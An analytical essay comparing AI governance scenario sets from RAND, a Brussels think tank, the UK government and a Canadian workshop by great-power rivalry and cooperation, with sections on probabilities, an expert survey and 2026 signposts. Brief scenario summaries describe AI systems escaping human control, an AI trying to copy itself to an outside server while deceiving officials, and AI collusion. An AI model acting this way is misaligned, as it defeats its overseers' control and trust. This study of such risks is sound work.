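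Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the scenario, objected that readers cannot easily tell which parts are predictions and which are hopes. He also disliked the emphasis on a race with China. Kokotajlo has since accepted much of the second point. He told 80,000 Hours that he wished the story had the United States regulate its own companies first and turn to a deal only if China then raced ahead. He thinks this would be more realistic and better policy, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones that slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too.

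## Comparing published AI governance scenarios

Research groups and governments have published many sets of AI scenarios since 2025, and hardly any two use the same axes. One team asks which country would gain from AGI, another how fast AI will improve, and a third how many people will lose their jobs to it. To compare their views on great-power rivalry and shared institutions, a planner has to translate each set into common terms. The comparison shows which futures several teams described and which they all left out.

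### A procedure for comparison

1. Record who the set is for, what year it describes and what its authors hold constant.
2. Record the axes and the method. Authors sometimes choose scenarios with one group of questions and then plot them on a chart with different axes, so note both.
3. Place each scenario on common scales for rivalry and cooperation. Go by the events in the story, and ignore its title and any scores its authors gave it.
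4. Write "unclear" wherever the story does not settle the matter.
5. Look for combinations that no scenario contains, and find out at what stage each team lost them.

Writing "unclear" takes some discipline, because a reader who knows that a scenario ends with AI systems taking over may assume that a fierce race between governments came first. That guess then appears in the results as if it were part of the scenario.

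The five-point hostility scale, from accommodation (1) to armed conflict (5), can be used to compare rivalry across scenarios. Each scenario below gets the highest score that American or Chinese conduct reaches in any column. A near-total chip ban therefore counts as confrontation (4) even if the scenario contains no other hostile act.

For cooperation, the comparison takes the concern of someone worried about losing control of AI and asks whether any common limit on frontier AI covers both the United States and China. The answer can be:

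- **None:** no common limit covers both countries.
- **On paper:** both accept a limit, but nobody can reliably confirm that they keep to it.
- **Verified:** both accept a limit, and the checks would probably catch a serious breach.

An alliance that excludes China counts as "none", however tightly it binds its members.

### Users, horizons and premises

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues wrote eight scenarios at RAND to help American policymakers prepare. They assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world, but gave no target year. They drafted the scenarios from published work and revised them after testing them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They looked for the outcomes with the greatest impact rather than the most probable ones.

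The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, worked on its five scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025, without assuming that AGI would arrive. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells them almost year by year from mid-2025, and most split into two endings, in 2029 or 2032.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also has five scenarios, meant for every British government department. It updates the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which the office developed in 2023 and published in April 2025. Across the scenarios, AI progress slows down, continues or accelerates sharply. They leave out any action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against them.

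Canada's scenarios came from a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Its report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The organisers invited participants to comment on a draft, but the final text does not necessarily represent all their views.

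These choices limit what each set can be used for. A reader cannot use the RAND set to study how rivalry would develop if AI progress stalled, because all eight scenarios assume that AGI is within reach. The British and Brussels sets do cover that case. But a British official could not use the British set alone to judge whether the UK might help bring about a treaty, because its scenarios include no new action by the British government.

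### What the axes leave out

Pavel and colleagues built eight scenarios by combining answers to two questions. The first is whether one actor leads AGI development or several race closely. The second is whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries or weakens both, or whether development halts. They concede that the questions are not fully independent. If training became cheap, for example, development would spread to more actors and the United States would find it harder to dominate.

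The team first organized its scenarios around institutions. The interviewees saw drafts under the headings "Governance Wins" and "Governance Loses". The two wins were a "New Renaissance", in which people keep AGI under control and use it for discovery, and "The Corked Bottle", in which they halt it. Only "The Corked Bottle" kept its name and place in the published set. Experts had objected to treating the outcome as the United States winning or losing, so the team wrote four outcomes instead of two. All four concern who gains power or whether AGI arrives at all, rather than institutions.

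Pavel and colleagues have no separate column for a future in which the United States and China both gain under rules that both keep. They considered an outcome in which the two countries gain equally relative to the rest of the world, but included it in the columns for American and adversary gains because such gains often favour one side.

The Centre for Future Generations plotted its scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Özcan and colleagues warn that neither dimension is precisely defined and that the positions are approximate. The chart was only a guide for readers, however. The team had chosen the scenarios with nine yes-or-no questions, two of which correspond closely to rivalry and cooperation:

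- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched big projects, such as investments of over $10 billion or nationalisations, to outpace each other in AI?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, agreed on a binding framework that restricts development above some threshold?

Nine such questions allow 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and published four of these judgements. One rules out an arms race unless AI can at least triple the speed of AI research, on the grounds that governments would not otherwise treat AI as a security priority. None of the four rules out an escalating rivalry alongside a binding agreement. Applying only these four would leave 210 combinations, 48 of which include both.

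The British team scored six uncertainties from 1 to 5. One of them, "global cooperation", covers both rivalry and institutions. At the low end, rivalry over powerful and militarised AI drives fragmentation and conflict. At the high end, nations agree on shared governance standards, although strategic competition and military use of AI continue. No score fits a world with both fierce conflict and shared standards, because it has features of both ends.

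The team set the ends of the axis at the extremes it found plausible for 2030, so a score of 5 means roughly the best anyone can expect in four years. A story with that score describes far less than full cooperation.

Three other scenario sets give even less attention to rivalry or institutions. The OECD's set has safety and inclusion as its axes, so two countries could be friends or enemies in any of its quadrants. The World Economic Forum's axes are geoeconomics and technology, which bring in rivalry over trade and finance but leave institutions to be described in the scenario narratives. UN Global Pulse, the UN secretary-general's innovation lab, has scenarios of data governance in 2050. They are relevant to what institutions might do, but they cover only one part of AI governance, and a planner would have to add the great powers. None of the three sets helps much in judging whether enemies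 could keep an agreement on frontier AI.

### Where the scenarios fall

The table covers the RAND, Brussels and British sets. It lists endings separately where they differ on rivalry or cooperation.

| Set | Scenario | What happens | Hostility | Common limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The United States and its allies deploy AGI under joint rules and deny rivals the means to keep up | 4 | None |
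| RAND | Cold War 2 | The United States and China build equivalent AGI and automated weapons, with Taiwan a flashpoint | 4 | None |
| RAND | The Wild Frontier | AGI spreads to states, companies and radicals, and nobody can control it | Unclear | None |
| RAND | The Corked Bottle | A treaty restricts AGI after an accident, and both powers evade it | 3 | On paper |
| RAND | The New '90s | Washington controls AGI together with American firms and decides who else may use it | 3 | None |
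| RAND | Authoritarian Advantage | AGI suits authoritarian rule, and China gains influence while America turns inward | Unclear | None |
| RAND | The AGI Coup | AI systems escape human control and become the dominant power | Unclear | None |
| RAND | Mushroom Cloud Computing | China fears permanent decline and risks war over Taiwan | 4–5 | None |
| Brussels | The Plateau: A Bright Winter | AI progress stalls, a trade war continues, and talk of an arms race fades | 3 | None |
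| Brussels | The Plateau: Decentralised Mayhem | Hackers use freely available models for a wave of attacks | 3 | On paper |
| Brussels | Big AI (both endings) | Three American companies dominate the world market | 3 | None |
| Brussels | Diplomacy: Licensed Utopia | A global licensing regime makes AI safe, but a few firms corner the market | 1–2 | Verified |
| Brussels | Diplomacy: Unstable Pause | Trust erodes, and AI safety becomes a new subject of rivalry | 3 | On paper |
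| Brussels | Arms Race, ending in war | State-backed competition leads to direct conflict | 5 | None |
| Brussels | Arms Race, ending in stand-off | The world stays polarised, but the powers avoid direct conflict | 4 | None |
| Brussels | Take-off | AI rapidly improves itself, and in one ending people lose control | Unclear | Unclear |
| UK | Slow Burn | AI progress slows, and governments use more trade controls | 3 | None |
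| UK | Open Frontier | Many countries compete at the frontier, and the world splits into two spheres | 4 | None |
| UK | Augmented Growth | The economy booms under safety standards that some countries may be evading | 2 | On paper |
| UK | Transformation Economy | Two American firms dominate, and Britain depends on them | Unclear | None |
| UK | Take-Off | An arms race leads governments to neglect safety, and AI systems hide their aims | 4 | None |

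Of the 21 entries, 16 have a hostility score. Seven of those score 4 or 5, and none of the seven has a common limit, even on paper. The only verified limit is in "Licensed Utopia", one of the two least hostile scenarios. None of these three sets therefore includes a scenario that combines intense rivalry with strong institutions.

The scenarios also omit the opposite case, in which Washington and Beijing get along well but never agree on anything. That seems quite possible, since friendly governments often see no urgent need for a treaty, and the GLOBE team did describe a world in which institutions fail without a superpower split. Together, the RAND, Brussels and British scenarios mostly fall along a single line from conflict to harmony.

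Several scores could reasonably change by a point. "The Corked Bottle" would score 4 if cheating on an arms control treaty counted as confrontation, and it would then combine intense rivalry with a treaty that exists only on paper. But no one-point change would produce a scenario that combines intense rivalry with a verified limit.

### How the teams lost the missing corner

The three teams ended up without a scenario that combines intense rivalry with strong institutions for different reasons, and only some of those reasons are relevant to whether that combination could happen.

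The British team places rivalry and cooperation on a single axis, where more rivalry means less cooperation, so its scenarios cannot combine high levels of both. Its guidance suggests testing plans against unexpected shocks, such as universal support for industry safety standards. The team says it does not expect such support, but that planners should ask what would follow from it. A strong global institution therefore appears in the British material only as a shock to add to a scenario.

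The Brussels team could record an arms race under a treaty, and none of its published rules removed that combination. It disappeared when the team sorted the surviving combinations into stories. The team defined the typical arms race as one in which AI research was automated, the American lead was narrow and no treaty existed. It then asked whether changing other answers, such as whether powerful models were freely available, would alter the story enough to justify a separate scenario. The team never wrote a story about an arms race under a treaty because its typical case already excluded one.

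Pavel and colleagues at RAND had the best argument for leaving out intergovernmental cooperation. Their interviewees said that cooperative approaches to AGI were unlikely to succeed unless the United States and China trusted each other, and many doubted that international governance was feasible at all. These informed opinions deserve some weight in planning. But the RAND team acknowledges that it interviewed mainly AI experts, and the best evidence on agreements between enemies comes from the history of arms control.

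A future's absence from the table is weak evidence that it is unlikely. The Brussels team left out a scenario in which nobody misuses powerful open models on a large scale, explaining that it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the overview of the set, describes the scenarios as thought-provoking starting points as well as plausible ones. Relevance to policymakers and the ability to provoke thought are both reasons to choose a scenario regardless of its probability.

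*AI 2040* describes in detail a situation missing from the other scenarios, in which two governments that distrust each other monitor each other's data centres. A planner using the RAND, Brussels or British scenarios could borrow from it, or could add one narrow, verified agreement to "Cold War 2" and see what changes.

### Institutions that follow accidents

Five of the entries contain a common limit, which in each case follows an accident, an alarming test or a wave of attacks.

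In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction, such as one that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into a treaty. In "Diplomacy", safety tests on an American model reveal hidden risks, and a second incident increases the pressure. In "Decentralised Mayhem", researchers remove the safeguards from a freely available model, and hackers use it to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China then hurriedly pass matching laws against publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In "Augmented Growth", earlier misuse and malfunctions have made safety a central issue in geopolitics.

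The laws in "Decentralised Mayhem" are an unusual form of cooperation, and the closest the Brussels team comes to joint restraint without trust. Relations between the three powers have worsened by then, each often ignores attacks on its rivals, and the next AI summit attracts mostly Western countries. Yet all three pass similar laws, apparently because each fears the same hackers. No institution checks whether anyone enforces the laws, and they cover only publication, so a company could train as large a model as it liked and keep it private.

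An accident does not always lead to an agreement. In the British "Take-Off", a leaked memo suggests that the leading AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server. Officials dismiss the warning, partly because the system is good at deceiving them and partly because they are in an arms race. Together, the scenarios imply that an accident leads rivals to cooperate only if their rivalry is still moderate at the time. The claim is plausible, but the test ban that followed the Cuban missile crisis gives it only mixed support, since the two powers had come close to war. None of the three teams tests the claim by writing the same accident into two scenarios with different levels of hostility.

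Özcan and colleagues come closest to explaining why governments manage to act. Their baseline for "Diplomacy" includes technical leadership from bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, public computing resources that governments can quickly redirect to safety work, and citizens in several countries who want more oversight. If these conditions matter, governments could prepare for an agreement before any accident by building up inspection skills and computing capacity. Pavel and colleagues say only that the warning must come early enough, which leaves policymakers little to do before it comes.

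The institutions have effects of their own once they exist, though the scenarios describe these effects more briefly than what caused the institutions. The licensing regime in "Licensed Utopia" makes AI stable and widely beneficial, and also protects licensed firms from competition. The treaty in "The Corked Bottle" slows AGI development but moves some of it into secret programmes. This gives the governments a new reason to be suspicious, and each watches the other for sudden scientific breakthroughs or unexplained economic growth.

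"Augmented Growth" is less clear about how much international standards help. In its summary, the standards keep AI systems mostly secure. In the longer account, that security comes mostly from technical progress after earlier accidents, and getting other countries to use the techniques is still an unsolved problem. A reader cannot tell how much worse things would be without the standards, which matters to anyone deciding whether to spend years negotiating them.

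### Middle powers and companies

Countries other than the United States and China appear mostly as customers. In the British scenario "Take-Off", the US government uses the best systems first, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access some months later, and the public gets access several months after that. In "Transformation Economy", profits flow abroad and Britain has little leverage in trade talks. In "Big AI", European computing centres open, but European systems remain 12 to 18 months behind American ones.

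Among the British scenarios, "Open Frontier" offers the widest choice of suppliers. Companies from the United States, Europe and China all compete, and middle powers depend less on Washington. It is also one of the more dangerous scenarios, because open models are hard to monitor, attacks outpace defences, and conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of chips. None of the British scenarios offers middle powers much of both independence and safety.

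Some middle powers have leverage. Pavel and colleagues point out that the United States cannot deny chips to its adversaries without the help of countries such as Japan and South Korea, because it does not control the whole semiconductor supply chain. If those allies fell out with Washington, "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" would probably fail. But "The New '90s" assumes that the United States relies far less on other countries, and its allies lose most of their influence over events. A middle power is most active in "Diplomacy", where Britain and the United States lead in shaping safety norms.

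*AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian workshop, lists among the main risks both attacks by rogue actors and the relative economic and military decline of nations that adopt AI too slowly or inadequately. A middle power's officials would be more likely than an American planner to list these together. For a middle power, the two concerns may even conflict, because rules that slow adoption could reduce the danger of attacks but increase the danger of decline.

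Companies are the main actors in the scenarios where rivalry between governments is less prominent. In the "Silicon Blackmail" ending of "Big AI", the three dominant American firms warn the European Union that stricter data rules could force them to cut services or leave. After months of talks, the EU weakens its plans. Several US states then propose audits of AI used in hiring and lending, and the firms threaten to stop operating there too. The US government and China play little part in these disputes.

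Where rivalry is intense, governments usually take control of AI companies. In the British "Take-Off", the American firms have merged into a partnership with the state, and China has nationalised its AI sector. The Brussels "Arms Race" also involves state-backed projects. "The New '90s" shows that a government may also take control when hostility is lower, if it believes that AI gives attackers the advantage.

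Putting companies in one scenario and governments in another makes the stories easier to tell, but it may lead planners to overlook cases that involve both. A company could be powerful enough to resist its own government in the middle of an arms race, for example by refusing military work or moving staff abroad. It could also lobby for more rivalry to win contracts.

### Misleading labels

Scenario sets can define similar-sounding axes differently, so the same world could sit at opposite ends of two of them. Pavel and colleagues call development decentralised if several actors race closely, so "Cold War 2" counts as decentralised although only two countries lead it. On the British distribution axis, a frontier that a few companies and countries monopolise is at the concentrated end.

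Two sets also each contain a scenario called "Take-off". The Brussels team deliberately separated "Take-off", which is about AI improving itself, from "Arms Race". The British "Take-Off" combines self-improvement, an arms race and misaligned AI. Anyone who matched the scenarios by name would wrongly conclude that both teams expect rapid progress to come with an arms race.

Labels can also mislead within a single set of scenarios. The British team gives both "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" a score of 1 for global cooperation. In "Take-Off", the score reflects an arms race as tense as the Cold War. In "Transformation Economy", which mentions no arms race, it reflects countries' dependence on foreign technology over which they have little say. Britain's health department changed the meaning again when it adapted the scenarios. It used global cooperation to cover whether the country builds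 or buys its AI and how much influence it has over standards. This suits a health service but doesn't cover relations between Washington and Beijing.

RAND's column headings can also mislead. "Cold War 2" is listed under futures that strengthen America's adversaries, yet the United States and China end up roughly equal. The heading is correct on RAND's definition, because China has gained relative to where it started. "The Corked Bottle" is listed under halted development, although both governments secretly continue to fund it in breach of their treaty. A reader who saw only the heading would wrongly conclude that the treaty had worked.

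### The scenario in the best corner

Authors often give one scenario most of the good outcomes. Pavel and colleagues begin with "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" and say that many policymakers and technologists hope for it. The scenario includes a strong alliance, a growing American lead, AI that obeys its developers, and defensive uses of AI that keep pace with offensive ones. The last two do not follow from the alliance, so a reader could easily credit allied cooperation with safety that Pavel and colleagues mostly assumed.

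"Augmented Growth" raises the same difficulty. The British team added it to balance risks with opportunities, and it has the highest scores for both security and cooperation. AI is equally capable in "Transformation Economy", but the two scenarios differ on all five other uncertainties, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of cooperation.

| Uncertainty | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
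|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 3 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 1 |
| Security | 5 | 4 |
| Adoption | 4 | 5 |
| Labour displacement | 2 | 4 |
| Global cooperation | 5 | 1 |

Most of the difference in prosperity between the scenarios comes from whether AI replaces workers or assists them, and from where the profits go. International standards have little to do with either. A planner can check what drives a scenario's outcome by changing one favourable assumption at a time. For example, the planner could keep the alliance in RAND's scenario together but assume that AI makes attacks much easier than defence, then consider whether its members would still want to share the technology. Pavel and colleagues partly answer this in "The New '90s", where the same change leads Washington to keep AGI under its own control.

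"Licensed Utopia" partly avoids the problem because the institution that makes AI safe in its scenario also has a drawback. Readers can then ask whether they would accept a few protected firms in exchange for a verified limit, which is closer to the choice a government might face.

### Agreement between teams that know one another

The four teams did not work separately, so a conclusion they share is weaker evidence for a planner than if they had reached it independently. The experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations included three people from CIGI, one from RAND, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. The centre also took upper limits for its computing estimates from *AI 2027*, and wrote that the first British set of scenarios had "further validated" its choice of method. Pavel and colleagues also cite *AI 2027*, including as a detailed example of how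 AI systems might collude.

Two of the centre's contributors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, later advised on or reviewed the British update. Hobbs is also first author on an OECD paper about AI trajectories to 2030, which the Government Office for Science lists among its sources.

It is legitimate for scenario projects to share advisers, since the field is small and reviewers with experience of other scenarios can spot mistakes. In one case, the Brussels team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but outside experts persuaded it that the powers might settle into a long stand-off, so it wrote both endings. But shared advisers can carry the same assumption from one set of scenarios to the next.

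Agreement between scenario sets is weaker evidence if their errors are correlated, and a standard formula can illustrate how much weaker. Averaging *n* estimates whose errors have an average correlation of *r* reduces error only as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, four sets would be equivalent to 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent sets. The formula is only a rough guide, because nobody has measured the correlation between scenario sets and scenarios are not numerical estimates.

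Agreement among the teams is also more informative on some points than on others. All of them treat the United States and China as the leading powers, but that was mostly a starting assumption. Their agreement on a link between accidents and treaties is more informative, since no team had to include one. Before relying on that link, a planner should find out whether the teams drew on separate evidence or on the same few people, and could ask arms control historians or Chinese officials who advised none of the teams about it.

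## Judging likelihood and checking scenarios against events

Planners cannot prepare equally for every scenario, so they need some way to judge which are more likely. A scenario's popularity among scenario writers is a poor guide, but planners can ask experts for probabilities or watch which scenario the world begins to resemble.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Climate researchers have argued publicly about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The IPCC's scenarios of 2000 had none, and in 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* that policymakers would have to guess the odds, although they knew less than the people who wrote the scenarios. Two of those writers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments, which are impossible for a century of social change.

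Schneider was right that readers will guess the odds if they are given none. Someone who receives four scenarios may well treat each as having a 25% chance. Suppose a ministry could train AI inspectors for £10 million, which would save it £60 million if governments agreed on verified limits and nothing otherwise. The training is worth paying for if the chance of such limits is above one in six. The ministry should go ahead at 25% but not at 10%, so its decision would depend on a probability that nobody chose.

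Likelihoods are also clearer in numbers than in words. In *Global Governance 2025*, the National Intelligence Council and EUISS called their conflict scenario "among the least likely". One reader might take that to mean 2% and another 20%, and no later event could show which reading was correct.

The best argument against assigning probabilities to scenarios is that each scenario combines many events. If a scenario contains ten events, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Adding detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely. A planner can sensibly ask how likely it is that the United States and China will be hostile in 2035, but the probability of RAND's "Cold War 2", or any other detailed scenario, happening exactly as written is close to zero.

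Most sets of scenarios also leave out some possible futures, so their probabilities cannot total 100%. Assigning probabilities may defeat the purpose of the exercise as well, because once one scenario is labelled 60% likely, managers will probably plan for it and stop discussing the rest. Some readers can also change the odds. For example, an American official who asks about the likelihood of a treaty with China works for one of the two governments that will decide.

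These objections apply mainly to probabilities for whole stories, and much less to probabilities for a defined outcome by a set date, such as a verified limit on frontier AI in both countries by 2035. A team can assign probabilities to such outcomes, or to the four quadrants of a grid, and keep some probability for "none of these", without assigning any to the stories.

### Tetlock's experiments

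Even for well-defined outcomes, imagining a future can make it seem more likely than it is. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely. The other judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would break off relations. The second outcome cannot be more likely, because it is only one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together, because the invasion gave the second group a reason to believe the break would happen.

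Dividing an outcome into parts has a similar effect. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that Stanford students put the share of American deaths from natural causes at 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who had scored experts' political forecasts for some two decades, tested whether the same thing happens in scenario exercises and described the experiments in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Participants considered the future of Canada, where Quebec might secede, and of Japan. Tetlock divided the possibilities into broad classes that covered every outcome, such as Canada holding together or breaking up, and then divided those into narrower ones. He compared the probabilities people gave the broad classes with those they gave the narrower possibilities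 after imagining how each might come about.

The probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes must sum to 1. After the scenario exercises, participants' probabilities summed to more than 1 because they had found each story plausible and raised its probability without lowering the others.

The experts most prone to this were those Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas. They had generally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most events by one big idea, but they were open-minded enough to see how almost any story could come true. This is a problem for scenario planning, because it tries to make people think more like foxes.

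A team building AI scenarios could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose its members read four stories, one for each combination of rivalry and institutions, and judge their probabilities at 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which total 1.5. Dividing each figure by 1.5 gives 0.33, 0.27, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 1, but this assumes that reading the stories raised every story's probability in the same proportion, and the most vivid one probably gained more. It would be better to collect probabilities before anyone reads the stories, starting with the broadest question, and to make people take probability from one outcome whenever they add it to another.

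### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed experts on AI and world order between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and published the results on 30 July. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, the experts used sliders from 0 to 100 to place the world of 2035 on two axes. One axis was the number of actors able to build frontier AI, from two or three to dozens. The other ran from "fully coherent" governance, in which all major countries follow common rules with enforcement, to "fully fragmented" governance, in which each has its own competing framework. Combining the two axes gave four worlds.

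| | Fragmented governance | Coherent governance |
|---|---|---|
| **A few can build frontier AI** | Contested Hegemony | Regulated Bipolarity |
| **Many can build frontier AI** | Fragmented Multipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

Most of the experts expected governance to be fragmented. On a scale where 100 is fully coherent, the mean score was 32 and the median 29. More than 80% gave a score below 50, and 52% below 30.

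The experts split on capability, with 46% expecting concentration and 54% expecting diffusion. Only 10% chose a score between 40 and 60, so an average would describe a world that few of them expected. The council's summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggests that one group expects better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make frontier models smaller and cheaper. Brandt and Segal add that respondents may have understood diffusion in different ways. The scale's end points make that likely, since a world with eight countries at the frontier fits neither "two or three" nor "dozens".

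The totals also limit how many experts can have chosen each world. If at least 80% expected fragmentation and 46% expected concentration, then between 26% and 46% expected both, which is Contested Hegemony. Between 34% and 54% expected Fragmented Multipolarity, and at most 20% expected the two coherent worlds together.

These figures are shares of experts, not probabilities. If every expert thought that fragmented governance had a 60% chance, all of them might put the slider on the fragmented side, and the survey would show 100%. A slider set at 30 also doesn't mean a 30% chance of coherent governance. In one question closer to a forecast, experts rated how likely it was that a binding multilateral treaty on frontier AI, with checks beyond voluntary reporting, would be in force by 2035. The answers ranged from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so they are ambiguous in the same way as other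 verbal odds.

Brandt and Segal then asked how certain events would change the experts' estimates if they happened within three years.

| Event | Who can build frontier AI | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict or acute crisis between the United States and China | 53% expect more concentration | 53% expect more fragmentation |
| Binding international treaty | 43% expect more concentration | More than 70% expect more coherence |
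| Serious AI accident | More than 60% expect more concentration | More than 70% expect more coherence |
| Large protests against AI | 22% expect concentration, 25% diffusion and 54% little effect | 44% expect more coherence and 35% little effect |

A conflict therefore pushes the world towards Contested Hegemony, while an accident or a treaty pushes it towards Regulated Bipolarity. Planners can learn little about governance from the answer about a treaty, because a binding treaty is already a form of coherence. On capability, Brandt and Segal think the experts may have had nuclear arms control in mind and expected a treaty to keep the frontier closed to newcomers. More than 60% of the experts also thought nationalising a leading laboratory would concentrate capability. More than 65% expected capability to diffuse if a company released an open model at the frontier or if a group of countries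 in the Global South pooled their computing power.

The answer about accidents agrees with the RAND, Brussels and British scenarios, in which common limits follow a scare, but it is still only an opinion about what would happen. The council's summary also overstates it, reporting that more than 70% consider an accident "the most likely trigger for change". The experts rated the effect of each event separately and were not asked which trigger was most likely. About as many expected a treaty to have the same effect as an accident.

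In the rest of the survey, the experts most often named the United States and China together as the drivers of a binding agreement. Almost 70% thought frontier laboratories would gain more leverage from AI than any other non-state actor, and 75% expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states. Only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep pace with AI. The experts also expected competing standards and thought military use of AI made war between great powers more likely.

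The sample is the main reason for caution. The council recruited its own members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes. Of the 232 people who described themselves, 84% were based in North America and 3% (about seven people) in East Asia and the Pacific. South and Southeast Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America each had less than 1%. Respondents were mostly men (68%), and 41% were 65 or older. While 73% claimed good knowledge of international relations, only 39% claimed good knowledge of AI's technical side.

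Younger respondents were more likely to expect capability to be concentrated. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected this, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or older. Giving the three groups equal weight would raise the overall figure only from 46% to about 49%, so the sample's age does not explain the disagreement. Reweighting cannot correct for the lack of Chinese respondents, because the council did not collect their opinions.

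Neither axis measures great-power rivalry. In Regulated Bipolarity, the two leading powers could be partners, or enemies who keep a treaty. Surveys by the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, come closer to measuring it. In *Welcome to 2036*, 70% of respondents thought China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that. In the previous edition, *Welcome to 2035*, 40% expected a world war by 2035. The surveys suggest that expectations of conflict have risen, but their figures, like the CFR's, are shares of respondents, so a planner cannot multiply the two sets together to get the probability of a quadrant.

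### Six signposts

A signpost is an observable event or measure, named in advance, that shows which scenario the world is moving towards. A good one has a date or a threshold, so that two people watching the same news would agree on whether it had happened. It should also be much more likely in one scenario than in another.

Mutual inspections of data centres can be much stronger evidence of mild rivalry than a friendly summit, even though summits get more news coverage. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst puts the chance of intense rivalry at 70% and of mild rivalry at 30%. If a summit has an 80% chance of happening in a given year under mild rivalry and 60% under intense rivalry, seeing one multiplies the odds of mild rivalry by 80/60, which raises its probability from 30% to only 36%. If inspections have a 30% chance under mild rivalry and 3% under intense rivalry,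 seeing them multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the probability from 30% to 81%.

The six signposts below follow that reasoning, with three for each axis.

| Axis | Signpost | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Chinese firms receive the AI chips that Washington has licensed, and Washington adds no new limits for 12 months | Milder rivalry |
| Rivalry | Official US–China talks on AI take place at least twice a year, and continue after a serious quarrel | Milder rivalry |
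| Rivalry | China blockades Taiwan or imposes customs inspections on ships going there | More intense rivalry |
| Cooperation | Washington and Beijing publish one agreed text that limits some development or use of AI and defines its terms | A common limit, at least on paper |
| Cooperation | Inspectors or instruments from outside check a frontier data centre in each country | A verified limit |
| Cooperation | A G7 government joins WAICO, or the United States and China sign the same new AI agreement in a wider forum | Shared institutions in place of rival blocs |

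Sabotage would be strong evidence of hostility, but it is not included as a signpost because a government that suffers an attack on a laboratory may hide it. A year without reported attacks would therefore be only weak evidence that hostility was absent.

Chip deliveries are on the list because licences alone can mislead. By mid-May 2026, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese firms, but none had received any, so an analyst who counted only licences would have wrongly recorded a thaw. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, Lizzi Lee explains that Beijing had slowed earlier purchases because officials disagreed over whether American chips would deepen China's dependence. Lee recommends watching shipments, volumes and uses to see which side is prevailing.

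### What happened in 2026

These signposts date from December 2026, so applying them to that year's events can show how they work but cannot test them. Polyscene's results on past wars were not forecasts for the same reason. The exercise is still useful because the evidence from 2026 points in several directions.

Four days after President Trump's mid-May visit to Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. However, Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to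 keep AI models away from non-state actors. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by stability. An analyst's score for the meeting would therefore have depended on which government's account they read.

Over the summer, the United States and China put their efforts into separate gatherings. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies joined the G7 leaders in France. In July, WAICO's first members signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Brookings stated its conclusion in the title of a briefing paper that month, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Such a divide makes shared institutions look less likely. But Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) claimed that Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared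 that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed new AI partnerships in Shanghai. These commentators had an interest in saying so, but if they were right, rival institutions can lead governments to talk as well as keep them apart.

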